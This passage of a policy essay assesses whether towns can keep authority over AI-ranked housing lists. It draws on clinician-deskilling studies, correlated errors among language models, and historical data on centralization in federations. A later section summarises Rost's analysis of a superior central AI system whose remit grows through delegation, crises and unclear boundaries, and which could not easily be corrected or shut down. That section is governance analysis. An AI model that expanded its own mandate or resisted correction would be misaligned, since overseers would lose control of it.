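A town that meets every requirement when its system goes live may not meet them five years later, because people can lose a skill when a machine does the work. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The tool was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

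Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

AI may not explain the whole fall in detection. The centres carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually high results. Even with the AI tool switched on, doctors found growths in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. This difference could be chance, or the patients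 or the pace of work in those months may have lowered detection with or without AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI tool. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

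| Share of examinations finding a growth | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The trial can't rule out a real loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

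There is little other evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI did better later, though it covered only six doctors. Housing officers may also differ from these doctors, who kept examining patients themselves, because an officer whose system ranks every applicant may stop ranking altogether.

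A town can fail a test it once passed if its officers lose skill. Suppose the town's system places 88 per cent of households correctly without review, and officers who check the list catch half of its errors without adding any of their own. The town then places 94 per cent correctly and passes a 90 per cent standard, which requires officers to catch at least one error in six. A few years later, the officers check less carefully and catch only one error in ten. The town now places 89.2 per cent correctly and fails, although neither the system nor the standard has changed.

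If the system were better, and right in 91 per cent of cases on its own, the town would pass even if its officers caught none of the system's mistakes. This weakness might go unnoticed until the council changed its criteria and needed someone who could judge the new list.

Reserving some cases for officers to rank unaided may not be enough to keep them competent. The Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the second period. A town should therefore test how well its officers do without the system. If they fail, the Norwegian result is a reason to give them a few months of unaided work and test them again before the ministry takes over.

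### The same mistakes everywhere

Thirty towns may each keep the right to decide and still all make the same mistakes. Suppose each town's system misplaces 8 per cent of households, and a thousand families each apply in two towns. If the errors are independent, both towns will misplace about 6 of those families. If the towns use the same model with the same criteria, both will misplace the same 80. Shared errors can occur under any of the three arrangements, including an open-weight model that the towns chose freely and run together.

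Buying models from different suppliers does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

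The study also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent had none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable. But if every employer uses the same model in the same way, the same 75 per cent of applicants get no interview.

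Sharing a model also had benefits. When employers in the simulation could keep making offers until they filled their posts, applicants who found work got employers they liked better if all the employers used the same model. Applying widely also mattered less, since someone who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who made one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A shared model could similarly help a family without the time to apply to several boroughs. Employers did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models made similar mistakes, so a town shouldn't choose a worse model just to be different.

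Testing is also less reliable when AI models make similar mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A town that checks its housing list with a second AI model will miss the errors that both models make. It needs some cases that experienced officers have ranked by hand, without seeing either model's list, and it should collect them while it still has officers who can do this.

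## What history shows about authority moving to the centre

A town that can run its own AI system today may later lose the authority to decide. Countries divided powers between levels of government long before AI, and the history of those divisions gives an assessor a starting estimate of the risk. Many scholars of federalism have expected authority to move to the centre, and this has happened with some powers in some countries.

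### Two predictions

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, recall that when Americans debated their constitution in the 1780s, its opponents feared rampant centralization, while James Madison thought the states were the greater threat to the balance. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville expected the central government to weaken. In 1888 the British scholar James Bryce judged that it had clearly grown over the first hundred years, though less than the constitution's opponents had forecast. He predicted that "the importance of the states will decline" as the national government gained in "majesty and authority".

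The German economist Johannes Popitz made a similar prediction about money. *El proceso de centralizacion gubernamental* (Blankart, 2000) describes how Popitz, a Berlin academic and senior treasury official, studied the changes in Germany's public finances as the empire gave way to a republic. He saw the central government taking a growing part in the affairs of states and municipalities that lacked resources. In 1927 he generalized this into a law that the largest budget exerts a power of attraction.

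Neither Bryce nor Popitz said when centralization would happen or how much there would be, so a single decade without it could not refute either prediction. Bryce wrote about authority and Popitz about budgets, and a state can keep its budget while losing its authority.

### Who spends the money

Researchers usually test Popitz's law with the central government's share of all public spending. Vaubel (1996), in *Constitutional safeguards against centralization in federal states*, compared this share across about 50 countries in 1989–91. It was significantly lower in federal states, in large countries and in countries with a high income per head. If centralization simply came with economic development, rich countries should have had higher shares. But the comparison shows little about drift because it doesn't follow any country through time. Dardanelli and colleagues list Vaubel and Blankart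 among those who found that fiscal centralization had increased over time in most federations.

Germany's public spending records go back far enough to trace the movement toward the centre. *Public Sector Centralization and Productivity Growth*, by Behnisch, Büttner and Stegarescu, compiles spending by level of government from 1881, but it excludes social insurance and the early figures are rough.

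| Share of German public spending | Central government | States | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 29% | 44% | 26% |
| 1913 | 28% | 36% | 37% |
| 1925–32 (average) | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| 1933–37 (average) | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| 1951 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 1997 | 43% | 37% | 20% |

Before the First World War the central share hardly moved, while the municipalities' share grew at the expense of the states'. By 1925, two years before Popitz published his law, the central share had jumped to 35 per cent. It climbed much further under the Nazis, who ended German federalism and rearmed, and one estimate puts it at 76 per cent in 1938. It declined from 1951.

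Stegarescu (2005), in *Centralizing Tendencies in the Public Sector in Germany*, reviewed the period from 1871 and found no conclusive evidence of the continuous centralization that Popitz's law implies. The centre gained at the states' expense until the Second World War, but wars and changes of regime caused the distinct shifts, and the states regained importance after 1950. Popitz had mistaken one large shift for a continuous trend. Between 1950 and 2001, growth in income per head had a decentralizing effect, which fits Vaubel's comparison across countries.

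The later recovery did little for the municipalities, however. Their share fell from 37 per cent in 1913 to 20 per cent in 1997, while the states' share was about the same in both years. The central government's gain therefore came almost entirely from the municipalities.

### Six federations, decade by decade

Spending figures don't show who writes the rules. The De/Centralisation Dataset scores rules and money separately for six federations, chosen because they are long established, constitutionally stable and continuously democratic. In each of 22 policy fields, including schools, health care, transport and social welfare, it gives one score for how far a state or province controls legislation and another for administration. A score of 1 means the central government has exclusive control, 4 means the two levels have equal control, and 7 means the states have exclusive control. Five more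 scores cover money, including the share of its revenue that a state raises itself and how strict the conditions on central grants are.

The team scored each federation every ten years from its foundation to 2010. Germany and India were each scored at 7 dates and the United States at 23, and the full dataset has 3,871 observations. The scores are judgements based on statutes, court rulings, budgets and scholarly studies, and outside experts checked them.

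Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, report the results. Control over legislation moved as follows.

| Federation | Founded | Control over legislation up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1789 | Steady centralization; 89% of changes favoured the centre |
| Switzerland | 1848 | Steady centralization; all changes favoured the centre |
| Canada | 1867 | Decentralization in the early twentieth century, some centralization later; slightly less centralized overall |
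| Australia | 1901 | Steady centralization; all changes favoured the centre |
| Germany | 1949 | Centralization, then a very slight reversal after 1980 |
| India | 1950 | Centralization, then a very slight reversal after 1980 |

By 2010 the average legislative score was around 3 in five of the federations, meaning the central government predominantly controlled the law. Canada scored about one point higher. Legislation on social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture moved furthest towards the centre. Housing is not among the 22 fields, but social welfare is probably the closest.

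Oates, whose theorem favours local provision, expected centralization to begin with money and spread to legislation. In most of these federations, however, legislation was centralized more than finance. American states and Swiss cantons kept much of their control over revenue but increasingly administered policies made by the central government. Bryce's prediction therefore fits these two countries better than Popitz's, because their states and cantons lost authority faster than revenue.

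Canada is the exception on every measure. It was the most centralized of the four older federations when it began and is now the least centralized of all six. Its policy changes were split equally between centralizing and decentralizing, and more of its fiscal changes favoured the provinces than the centre. The largest shift to the provinces was in employment relations. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this history to a combination of causes, chiefly Canada's two national communities. Canada shows that a federation can last for well over a century without drifting to the centre.

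Some of the drift in the other five depends on how much power the centre held at the start. The American and Swiss central governments had few powers at first, so they could hardly have lost many. Germany and India started with strong centres and moved much less. States had also scarcely used some of the powers they lost. American states had nearly full control of environmental protection in 1790, when very little environmental law existed. Towns today are in a similar position with AI, since many have the right to set rules for it but have not yet written any.

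A study confined to stable federations also leaves out cases like Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which decentralized as far as possible by breaking up, so its results apply only to federations that survive.

### Federations that changed regime

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2023), in *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations*, extended the scoring to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan, which have all alternated between democracy and authoritarian rule. They scored every year up to 2020 and added measures of whether the states chose their own governments.

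Legislation became more centralized in all five federations over their whole histories. The average score fell by 2.38 points in Argentina, which had started with the most decentralized policies of the five, and by only 0.36 in Pakistan. But policy became less centralized in all five between 1970 and 2020. These federations went through cycles, whereas most of the stable democracies had moved steadily in one direction.

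Most of the ten authoritarian regimes in the study closed the states' elected institutions, often cutting the score from 7 to 1 in one step, and a return to democracy typically restored them. The effect on policy was weaker and less predictable, and authoritarian rulers did not always centralize it. Nigeria's military government of 1966–78 centralized heavily, whereas Argentina's military rulers of 1955–57 gave policy powers back to the provinces after the interventionist presidency of Juan Perón.

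Authority over one matter can return from the centre while authority over another stays there. Pakistan had the most striking reversal. Its eighteenth constitutional amendment, passed in 2010, strengthened the provinces so much that by 2020 they appeared to control more of their own legislation than the states of any continuously democratic federation except Canada. In Mexico, however, the score for the proportion of revenue that states raised themselves fell by five points between 1945 and 1995, and democratization did not restore it.

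Other reversals have been smaller. After some wars, governments restored much of the division of powers that had existed before wartime centralization. According to the Forum of Federations' *Federal Republic of Germany*, a 2006 reform gave German states the right to deviate from federal law on administrative institutions and procedures. Reforms in 2009 and 2017 moved Germany back towards uniformity.

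### Regions that gained authority

The Regional Authority Index points to the opposite trend, from the centre to the regions. It covers 96 countries from 1950 to 2018, according to Princeton University's *Measuring Regional Authority*, and most of them are not federations. The index gives a score from 0 to 30 by adding two parts, self-rule and shared rule. Self-rule is a region's authority over its own residents. It depends on whether the region elects its own assembly and executive, how many policies it is responsible for, and how freely it can tax and borrow. For fiscal autonomy, a region gets 1 point if it sets the rate of a minor tax, such as one on tourists, and 4 if it sets both the base and the rate of a major tax, such as income tax. Shared rule is the region's say in national decisions, including laws and constitutional changes.

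Schakel's *Measuring Federalism and Decentralisation* tracks the 50 countries with a continuous record from 1950. In the 38 that are not federal, average self-rule doubled from 4.1 to 8.2 by 2010, while shared rule stayed at about 1. In the 12 federal countries, self-rule rose only from 15.2 to 16.7 and shared rule from 5.8 to 7.6. Average self-rule in the non-federal countries was therefore still about half that in the federal ones in 2010.

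Some of the rise came from countries creating their first regional governments. *Multilevel governance* (Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, 2020) counts 22 European countries that have created new tiers of subnational government since the 1960s. After communism fell, several countries in central and eastern Europe set up regions, partly to make government more democratic and partly so that accountable bodies could allocate EU development funds. Belgium became a federation, and the United Kingdom devolved powers to Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and London. Across Europe, regional authority has risen by 7 per cent since 1990 and local authority, measured on a separate index, by 6 per cent.

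Some places gained more than others. Hooghe and colleagues trace the Belgian and British reforms to political movements built around territorial identity. Shair-Rosenfield, Schakel and colleagues (2021), in *Language difference and regional authority*, found that a region with a distinct language tends to have more authority in a democracy and less under authoritarian rule. Few towns can cite a distinct language or identity as grounds for running their own housing list.

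A town may also gain no authority when its region does. Hooghe and colleagues cite a ranking of forty European countries that puts British local authorities among the weakest. Devolution to London did not in itself give Havering Council any more say over its flats. A new regional government might even take over work from its towns, and the region's score would then rise even though authority had moved up from the towns.

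### How both records can be right

The two datasets disagree most sharply about Canada, Switzerland and the United States. Between 1950 and 2010, the self-rule score on the Regional Authority Index did not change in any of the three. Dardanelli and colleagues object that the index gives most weight to institutions and misses subtle shifts in policy, which is how federations usually change. American states had elected legislatures, their own taxes and a wide range of responsibilities in both 1950 and 2010, but federal law came to determine more of what they could do with these powers.

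Different starting points explain much of the remaining difference. The De/Centralisation Dataset begins when each federation was founded, and some of those federations had weak centres, which left more room to centralise. The index begins in 1950 and consists mainly of countries where regions had little authority or did not exist, so most of the room for change was towards decentralisation.

The datasets also differ in how they count local or regional influence over central decisions. Suppose a national board, on which each of the four towns in the earlier example has a vote, now decides for all of them how much waiting time should count. The De/Centralisation Dataset would record a loss of autonomy, because the towns can no longer decide alone. The Regional Authority Index would record a loss of some self-rule and a gain in shared rule, so the towns' total score might even rise. Much of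 the rise among federations on the index comes from gains in shared rule. By the standard of subsidiarity, however, a decision has moved to the centre when states lose control of their own policy, even if they gain influence over national policy.

### What spending shares miss

Between the early 1950s and about 1980, the German states' share of public spending rose, as Behnisch and colleagues show, while control over legislation moved to the centre, according to the De/Centralisation Dataset. The spending figures don't reflect this shift, nor do they reflect how little control the states had over their revenue, which Behnisch and colleagues also point out.

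Argentina is a similar case. Of the five federations in the later study, it had centralized its policies the most since its foundation, and it had also centralized its finances heavily. But Vaubel found that its central government had a much smaller share of spending than his model predicted, so an assessor who looked only at spending would have thought its provinces unusually strong.

The same thing could easily happen with a housing list. Suppose a town spends £2 million a year on housing officers and software. A new national law then fixes the criteria and their weights and requires every town to use the ministry's model. The town still spends £2 million on officers and software, so its share of public spending hasn't changed, but it now decides only whether to sign the offers.

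Spending shares can also suggest a loss of authority that did not happen. The German states' share of public spending fell from 44 to 36 per cent between 1881 and 1913, but their spending grew from 4.7 to 5.9 per cent of national product, while municipal spending grew faster. Similarly, a central government that spends more on defence or pensions raises its share without taking anything from towns.

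Recent American budgets are hard to interpret for this reason. Federal spending, unadjusted for inflation, rose from about $4.4 trillion in the 2019 budget year to about $6.8 trillion in 2021, when Congress was responding to the pandemic. It fell for two years and then rose to about $7 trillion in 2025. But grants to state and local governments also rose between 2019 and 2021, from about $0.7 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Counting those grants as federal spending makes government look more centralized than counting them as state and local spending. Neither method measures how much freedom state and local governments had in using the money, which depends on the conditions of each grant.

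### A base rate for an assessor

Ten of the eleven federations in the two studies by Dardanelli and colleagues had more centralized legislation at the end of the record than at the beginning. This is a reasonable base rate for whether a federation's centre will gain authority over a century or more, but it is much too high for the next few decades. In the most recent part of the record, from 1970 or 1980 onwards, seven of the eleven moved slightly away from the centre: Germany, India and all five federations that had changed regime.

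Most assessors need a forecast that covers only the years until the next review. In the later study, Argentina had the largest fall in average legislative score, 2.38 points in 158 years, or about 0.15 a decade. Pakistan had the smallest, 0.36 points in 64 years, or about 0.06 a decade. If every change were a single point, the net chance that a given field moved one step towards the centre would be between 6 and 15 per cent in a decade, and about half that in five years. This assumption is fair because single-point steps made up more than three quarters of the legislative changes in the six stable democracies.

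The changes behind that average were spread unevenly. In the busiest decade for any of the six federations, 17 of 44 policy scores (39 per cent) changed, while in some other decades none did. An assessor who thinks AI is setting off a burst of new legislation should use a figure closer to the rate in the busy decades. One who sees no sign of a burst can start from about 3 to 8 per cent over five years.

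The figure of ten in eleven doesn't apply to a unitary state such as the United Kingdom, where the record since 1950 gives more reason to expect regions to gain authority than to lose it. It also doesn't apply to a dispute between a town and its own state, because the De/Centralisation Dataset treats local governments as parts of their state. If a state took the housing list away from all its towns, no score would change. The evidence on towns is thin and mixed. German municipalities' share of spending roughly halved during the twentieth century, while the authority of local governments in Europe has risen a little since 1990.

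All these rates measure formal authority, the kind visible in laws, budgets and elected institutions. A town whose officers began approving whatever the ministry's system recommends would score the same as before on all of them. An assessor should therefore use the historical rate only to estimate the risk to formal authority, and judge the risk to real authority separately, for instance by how often officers depart from the system's recommendations and how often they are right when they do.

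## How authority moves upward after it has been assigned

The historical base rate is a rough guide to how often authority moves to the centre, but it doesn't show an assessor what to look for in a particular town. Economists and historians have documented causes of this shift, which are more useful because each leaves its own traces. Several can move authority to the centre without any new law about who decides.

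### Money with conditions

Popitz based his law that the largest budget attracts power on an observation that Blankart quotes. German states and towns had to carry out national laws and deal with local emergencies, but they could neither raise more money nor cut other spending, so they needed the central government to pay. Popitz thought there was no effective remedy.

Britain shows the process over a longer period. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Central and Local Government Expenditures*, found that rates (the local property tax) and minor local income paid for 75 per cent of local authorities' current spending in 1890, 64 per cent in 1928 and 46 per cent in 1955. Central grants made up the difference. The central government had caused some of this dependence by exempting farm premises and partly exempting industrial premises from rates. It then introduced a general grant meant to replace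 at least some of the lost income.

The conditions of the grants mattered as much as their size. Before 1921, some grants were as specific as funding for cookery teaching. Between 1928 and 1933, grants rose from 36 to 46 per cent of local current spending, yet the part tied to particular services fell from 34 to 28 per cent, because authorities could spend the new general grant on anything. Authorities depended more on the centre for money but may have been freer in how they spent it. By 1955 the tied part had risen to 46 per cent. Peacock and Wiseman also describe how the centre attaches strict conditions to get a new service started, then relaxes them once most places meet a minimum standard, so conditional grants don't have to reduce local control permanently.

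A ministry could offer to pay for a town's computing if the town uses an approved model, sends in its files and adopts national criteria for ranking applicants. Adopting those criteria would take from the town the part of the decision that self-government protects best. Conditions can also affect the rules for using AI, as with American federal funding conditions aimed at state AI laws. An assessor should read the grant agreement as well as the budget, and ask whether the town could run its system for a year without the money. A town can refuse the conditions if the grant covers a tenth of its budget, but if the grant covers most of it, the ministry can take control of more of the decision by adding a condition.

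### Emergencies

British government spending rose steeply in both world wars and then fell, but never to its pre-war level. *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, another chapter of Peacock and Wiseman's book, calls this the displacement effect. Wars also leave the central government with new sources of revenue and make people readier to accept central control of new activities. Between 1936 and 1948, all the growth in government spending as a share of national product happened at the centre. Local spending stayed at about 9.5 per cent of national product, but its share of all government spending fell from 38.8 to 23.4 per cent.

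Peacock and Wiseman's figures also make it possible to leave out defence and debt interest, which towns would never have paid for.

| Local share of British government spending | 1910 | 1928 | 1938 | 1950 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 48% | 36% | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| Without defence and debt interest | 73% | 60% | 58% | 33% | 40% |

On the narrower measure, the shift across the First World War is fairly modest, partly because towns took on a large new task in public housing. The shift across the Second World War is larger than it appears in the overall figures. In 1948 the central government took over poor relief and general health services from local authorities. Peacock and Wiseman warn against blaming war alone, since easier travel had also led people to expect the same standards everywhere.

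Tax powers have been slow to return too. Blankart describes how the central governments of Canada and Australia took over income tax to pay for the Second World War. Canadian provinces could not levy their own again until 1962, and even then they all had to use the same progression of rates. Australia decided in 1978 to return the power partially, but by 2000 Blankart saw no sign that the decision had taken effect.

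With AI, the emergency might be a cyberattack that disables thirty towns' housing systems. The ministry ranks the towns' applicants for three months. Meanwhile, it imports the files, the towns' software contracts lapse, and their engineers find other jobs. The towns may regain formal authority when the emergency ends, but by then the ministry has a working system and each town has to justify the cost of starting again.

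The warning signs are an emergency order with no end date, a renewal without fresh evidence, and a town that has never practised restarting its own system. An assessor should compare the ministry's powers a year after the crisis with those it had before. Comparing them with their peak during the crisis would make any reduction look like a return to normal.

### Lower governments that want to be relieved

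Sometimes lower governments ask the centre to take their powers. Blankart thinks this explains Germany's centralization after 1949 better than Popitz's law does. States that set their own taxes have to compete, because residents compare their bills and some of them move. The states could escape that pressure by all charging the same, but a voluntary agreement would be unstable, since each state could gain by undercutting the others. A national tax law enforces the agreement. The states could vote for one in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the national parliament where their governments sit. In return, the national government received a share of the revenue and more power to regulate.

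Between 1950 and 1995, taxes set by national law rose from 61 to 93 per cent of German tax revenue, excluding social insurance. In Switzerland they fell from 60 to 47 per cent. Blankart attributes the difference to who can give the centre new powers. In Germany the two chambers of parliament can grant them by a qualified majority, while Switzerland requires a referendum. Swiss voters had voted 23 times since 1917 on federal income and sales taxes. They rejected 40 per cent of the proposals at the first attempt, and when they did approve one, they usually granted the power for only 10 to 15 years.

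*The Political Economy of Policy Centralization* (2001) supports this explanation with a model of two jurisdictions, in which centralization is more likely when elected politicians choose it than when voters do. Stegarescu's *Economic Integration and Fiscal Decentralization*, a study of 23 rich countries, found evidence against it. As trade grew, provision for national referendums was associated with more centralized spending, though its yes-or-no measure of referendums was crude. The German states' motive is also uncertain. The official aim was equal living conditions across the country, but Blankart replies that income gaps between regions narrowed no faster in Germany than in Switzerland.

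*The political economy of centralization and the European Community* (Vaubel, 1994) lists further reasons why lower-level politicians might welcome centralization. They may want someone else to blame for an unpopular policy, or hope for a job at the centre. They may also trade away powers that belong to a level below their own. Until shortly before Vaubel wrote, for instance, the German federal parliament could transfer the states' exclusive powers to the European Community even if every state government voted against it. Towns risk losing powers in the same way when a state negotiates with the centre on their behalf.

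A council whose ranking system has just made a scandalous mistake has a reason to want the ministry to take responsibility for the next list. Councils that compete to keep applicants away by tightening their residence rules also have a reason to ask for a national rule. That rule would correct a real spillover, so the assessor has to separate good requests from self-serving ones. Blankart's argument about Germany suggests how. He argues that payments between states would have been enough to correct spillovers, and concludes that sharing out nearly all the important taxes served another purpose. Similarly, councils that ask the ministry only to settle conflicting residence rules are probably solving a coordination problem, but those that also want one national model and an end to published error rates for each town may be trying to avoid comparison.

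### Growth that doesn't reverse

These motives can explain why a centre is large. Vaubel argues that it keeps growing because institutions are easier to found than to abolish. The central government expands when voters want more from it, and the larger it already is, the more strongly it responds to those demands and the more weakly it responds when voters want less.

Vaubel expresses this response asymmetry as an equation, which can be simplified as follows. Let *L* be the number of people the centre employs. The centre hires 1 + *L*/100 people for each unit increase in demand and sheds 1 − *L*/100 for each unit decrease. A centre with 20 staff hires 12 more when demand rises by 10. When demand drops back by 10, it has 32 staff and sheds only 6.8, which leaves 25.2. A second identical cycle leaves it with about 31.5, more than half as large again as it was at the start, although voters want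 exactly what they wanted then.

Vaubel adds two thresholds. Once the centre has a bigger budget and more staff than a region, the region's most competitive politicians and officials want to move there, which strengthens the centre and weakens the region. Once the centre has more resources than all the regions together, it can overcome their joint resistance. He judged that the United States had passed both.

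Vaubel tested the idea about careers by scoring the 75 European commissioners appointed between 1958 and 1992 on the office they had held just before, from 1 for a recent national minister to 3 for someone without comparable office. In 1988 the Community's budget was larger than the central budgets of Luxembourg, Ireland, Portugal, Greece and Denmark, so the job should have looked more attractive to senior politicians from small countries. As expected, Irish commissioners averaged 1.2 and German ones 2.5. But Portugal's averaged 3, and the link between a country's budget and its commissioners' seniority was weaker after 1973. The test also shows only where ambitious people go, and authority may not move with them.

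Vaubel suggests that complete centralization may be the only stable outcome unless the inefficiency of an oversized central government limits it. His own figures for Canada give reason to doubt this. The central government's share of public spending there fell from 54 per cent in the early 1970s to 52 per cent by the mid-1980s.

The threshold for careers may matter most for AI, because so few people in local government can configure and test a model. If a town has two such engineers and the ministry hires one, the town loses half its capacity even though its powers and budget stay the same. Its officers may also lose skill through disuse. An assessor can count the specialists who have left for the ministry and record how long their posts stayed empty. To look for the asymmetry, the assessor can check what happened when demand for one of the ministry's AI services last fell. If the ministry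 has never closed or shrunk such a service, a promise that its housing system is temporary deserves little weight.

### A vote at the centre

Seats on the body that makes central decisions may make centralization easier, even though they seem to protect towns. Stegarescu tracked lower governments' share of public spending in 23 countries from 1970 to 2001. As a country's trade grew, this share tended to fall if regional governments appointed the members of a national chamber, as they do in Germany and Austria. For each rise in trade equal to 10 per cent of national income, the share ended about 2.2 percentage points lower than it would have without such a chamber.

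Stegarescu's explanation resembles Blankart's. Regional governments, particularly those of poor regions, can use their votes to limit competition and obtain more redistribution from the centre. A more innocent explanation also fits. Regions with a guaranteed voice may reasonably accept more central decisions because they have less to fear from them.

The finding depends on counting only chambers whose members are appointed by regional governments, and broader definitions gave the opposite result. The study also treated the chambers as fixed features of each country, so it can't show what happens when a country creates such a chamber.

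A national board that gives each town a vote on the ministry's ranking system may still not represent what the towns want. If its members are housing directors, they may prefer a common system that spares them work and criticism, even where their councillors or residents would rather keep control. An assessor should list what each town decided alone before the board existed, count how many of those decisions the board now makes, and find out whether an outvoted town can keep its own setting.

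### A more capable system at the centre

The mechanisms described so far can operate even if the centre is no better at the work than lower levels. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a centre that is far better. It imagines an AI system that greatly exceeds every human institution across many areas of government. A constitution confines the system to a stated task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and lower levels keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, so the problems come from the difference in capability.

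Rost judges the arrangement by six conditions and treats each as necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can accept the system's authority for reasons they are able to follow | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Someone can examine its decisions, demand reasons and impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
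| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest its decisions, so it has no power to interfere at will | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels have shown they cannot, and its remit stays there | Fails, but better institutions might solve the problem |
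| Resilience | Government keeps working if the system breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might solve the problem |

Rost accepts that some problems exceed what lower levels can handle, and that a higher level should take those on. The difficulty is limiting the higher level to those problems. Rost describes three ways its remit grows, and each calls for a different remedy.

Along the first route, lower-level legislatures see how well the system performs and keep delegating tasks to it. Each transfer is democratic, but together they leave the lower level with little to decide. Rost proposes constitutional rigidity, which makes transfers harder to pass than ordinary legislation.

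Authority can also move upward by a second route, during a crisis. The system comes under pressure to act beyond its mandate, and because its intervention works, legislators are likely to approve it afterwards. The remedy is to agree on a protocol before any crisis. Rost's historical model is the Roman dictatorship, which was limited to six months. Cincinnatus resigned soon after ending a military emergency in sixteen days. Rost thinks the limit held because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people who could punish him, and that they could not have punished a far more capable AI system.

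The third way authority moves upward is through unclear boundaries between levels. A housing decision can depend on a family's health, debts and school places, so when a system detects these links, coordination becomes a reason to extend its work into health, debt and schooling. Rost proposes an independent body to rule on where one level's authority ends. A country that blocks one of the three routes still has to deal with the other two.

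Rost argues that even a rule letting the centre act only after "demonstrated incapacity" at lower levels would not slow the upward movement of authority. If the central system is better than any lower institution at virtually every task, the condition is trivially met for one task after another and stops excluding anything. The remaining reason to keep authority at lower levels is the value of self-government, which a demonstration of superior performance cannot refute. But institutions would have to defend self-government against a system that can show how much good it would do with a wider remit.

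Rost nevertheless considers this a problem that institutional design could address. Political theory has tools for it because courts and constitutions already deal with written mandates and disputed boundaries. What political theory lacks is a way to justify a decision to citizens who could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

The German case shows how one of the remedies can fail. The constitution already required a qualified majority for new federal powers, and the state governments had votes in the chamber that approved them. A rule like this protects the lower level only if the people who must consent have a reason to refuse, as Swiss voters did because they would pay the new taxes.

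The boundary body has a different weakness, because deciding whether housing can be separated from health may require it to assess an argument that only the central system fully understands. Rost concedes that enforcing the limits raises again the question of whether anyone can correct such a system. Design is therefore most promising where the boundary can be applied without judging the system's reasoning. A court could enforce a rule that the ministry's system may not rank a town's applicants, but it would struggle with a rule that lets the system act wherever coordination requires.

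### If the towns have capable systems too

Rost assumes a single superior system, held at the centre, as the simplest case, and suggests that several systems checking one another might reduce the dangers of breakdown and domination. For subsidiarity, though, the location of the systems matters more than their number, because five rival systems in the ministry would leave the towns as weak as one would.

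Suppose instead that the towns can run systems as good as the ministry's. It is then no longer trivial to show that the towns are incapable, and legislatures lose their main reason for delegating along Rost's first route. In the four-town example, the capability gap drops to zero, and coordination is the only remaining reason to give the decision to the ministry. Sometimes that would still be enough, as with flats adapted for wheelchairs, because better software can't find a family that isn't on the borough's own register.

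Authority can still move upward by the other two routes. Housing and health remain connected however capable the town's system is, and a central government still has more money and wider legal powers in an emergency. Conditional grants and the ministry's recruitment of local staff don't depend on a better model either. Towns that rent their systems from the same company may also lose some authority to that supplier, even if they lose none to the ministry.

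Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so the centre can usually have the better system. But for a task with a fixed standard, the town's system may soon be good enough.

### If competence means meeting a minimum

Whether "good enough" counts depends on the standard of competence. Rost infers that a town is incapable because a central system outperforms it, but that shows only that the town is less capable. The condition becomes trivial only if incapacity means doing worse than the centre, which is the comparative reading of subsidiarity.

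On the threshold reading, the ministry must produce evidence of the town's own failures, and a more impressive central model is not such evidence. This holds even if Rost is right that only the centre has a superior system, so the threshold reading gives a town a stronger defence than hoping to match the ministry's software.

Rost's claim still holds for tasks that involve adversaries, such as detecting forged letters and defending the server, because the minimum needed for them rises as the best system in use improves. A town may have to give up those tasks while still ranking applicants itself.

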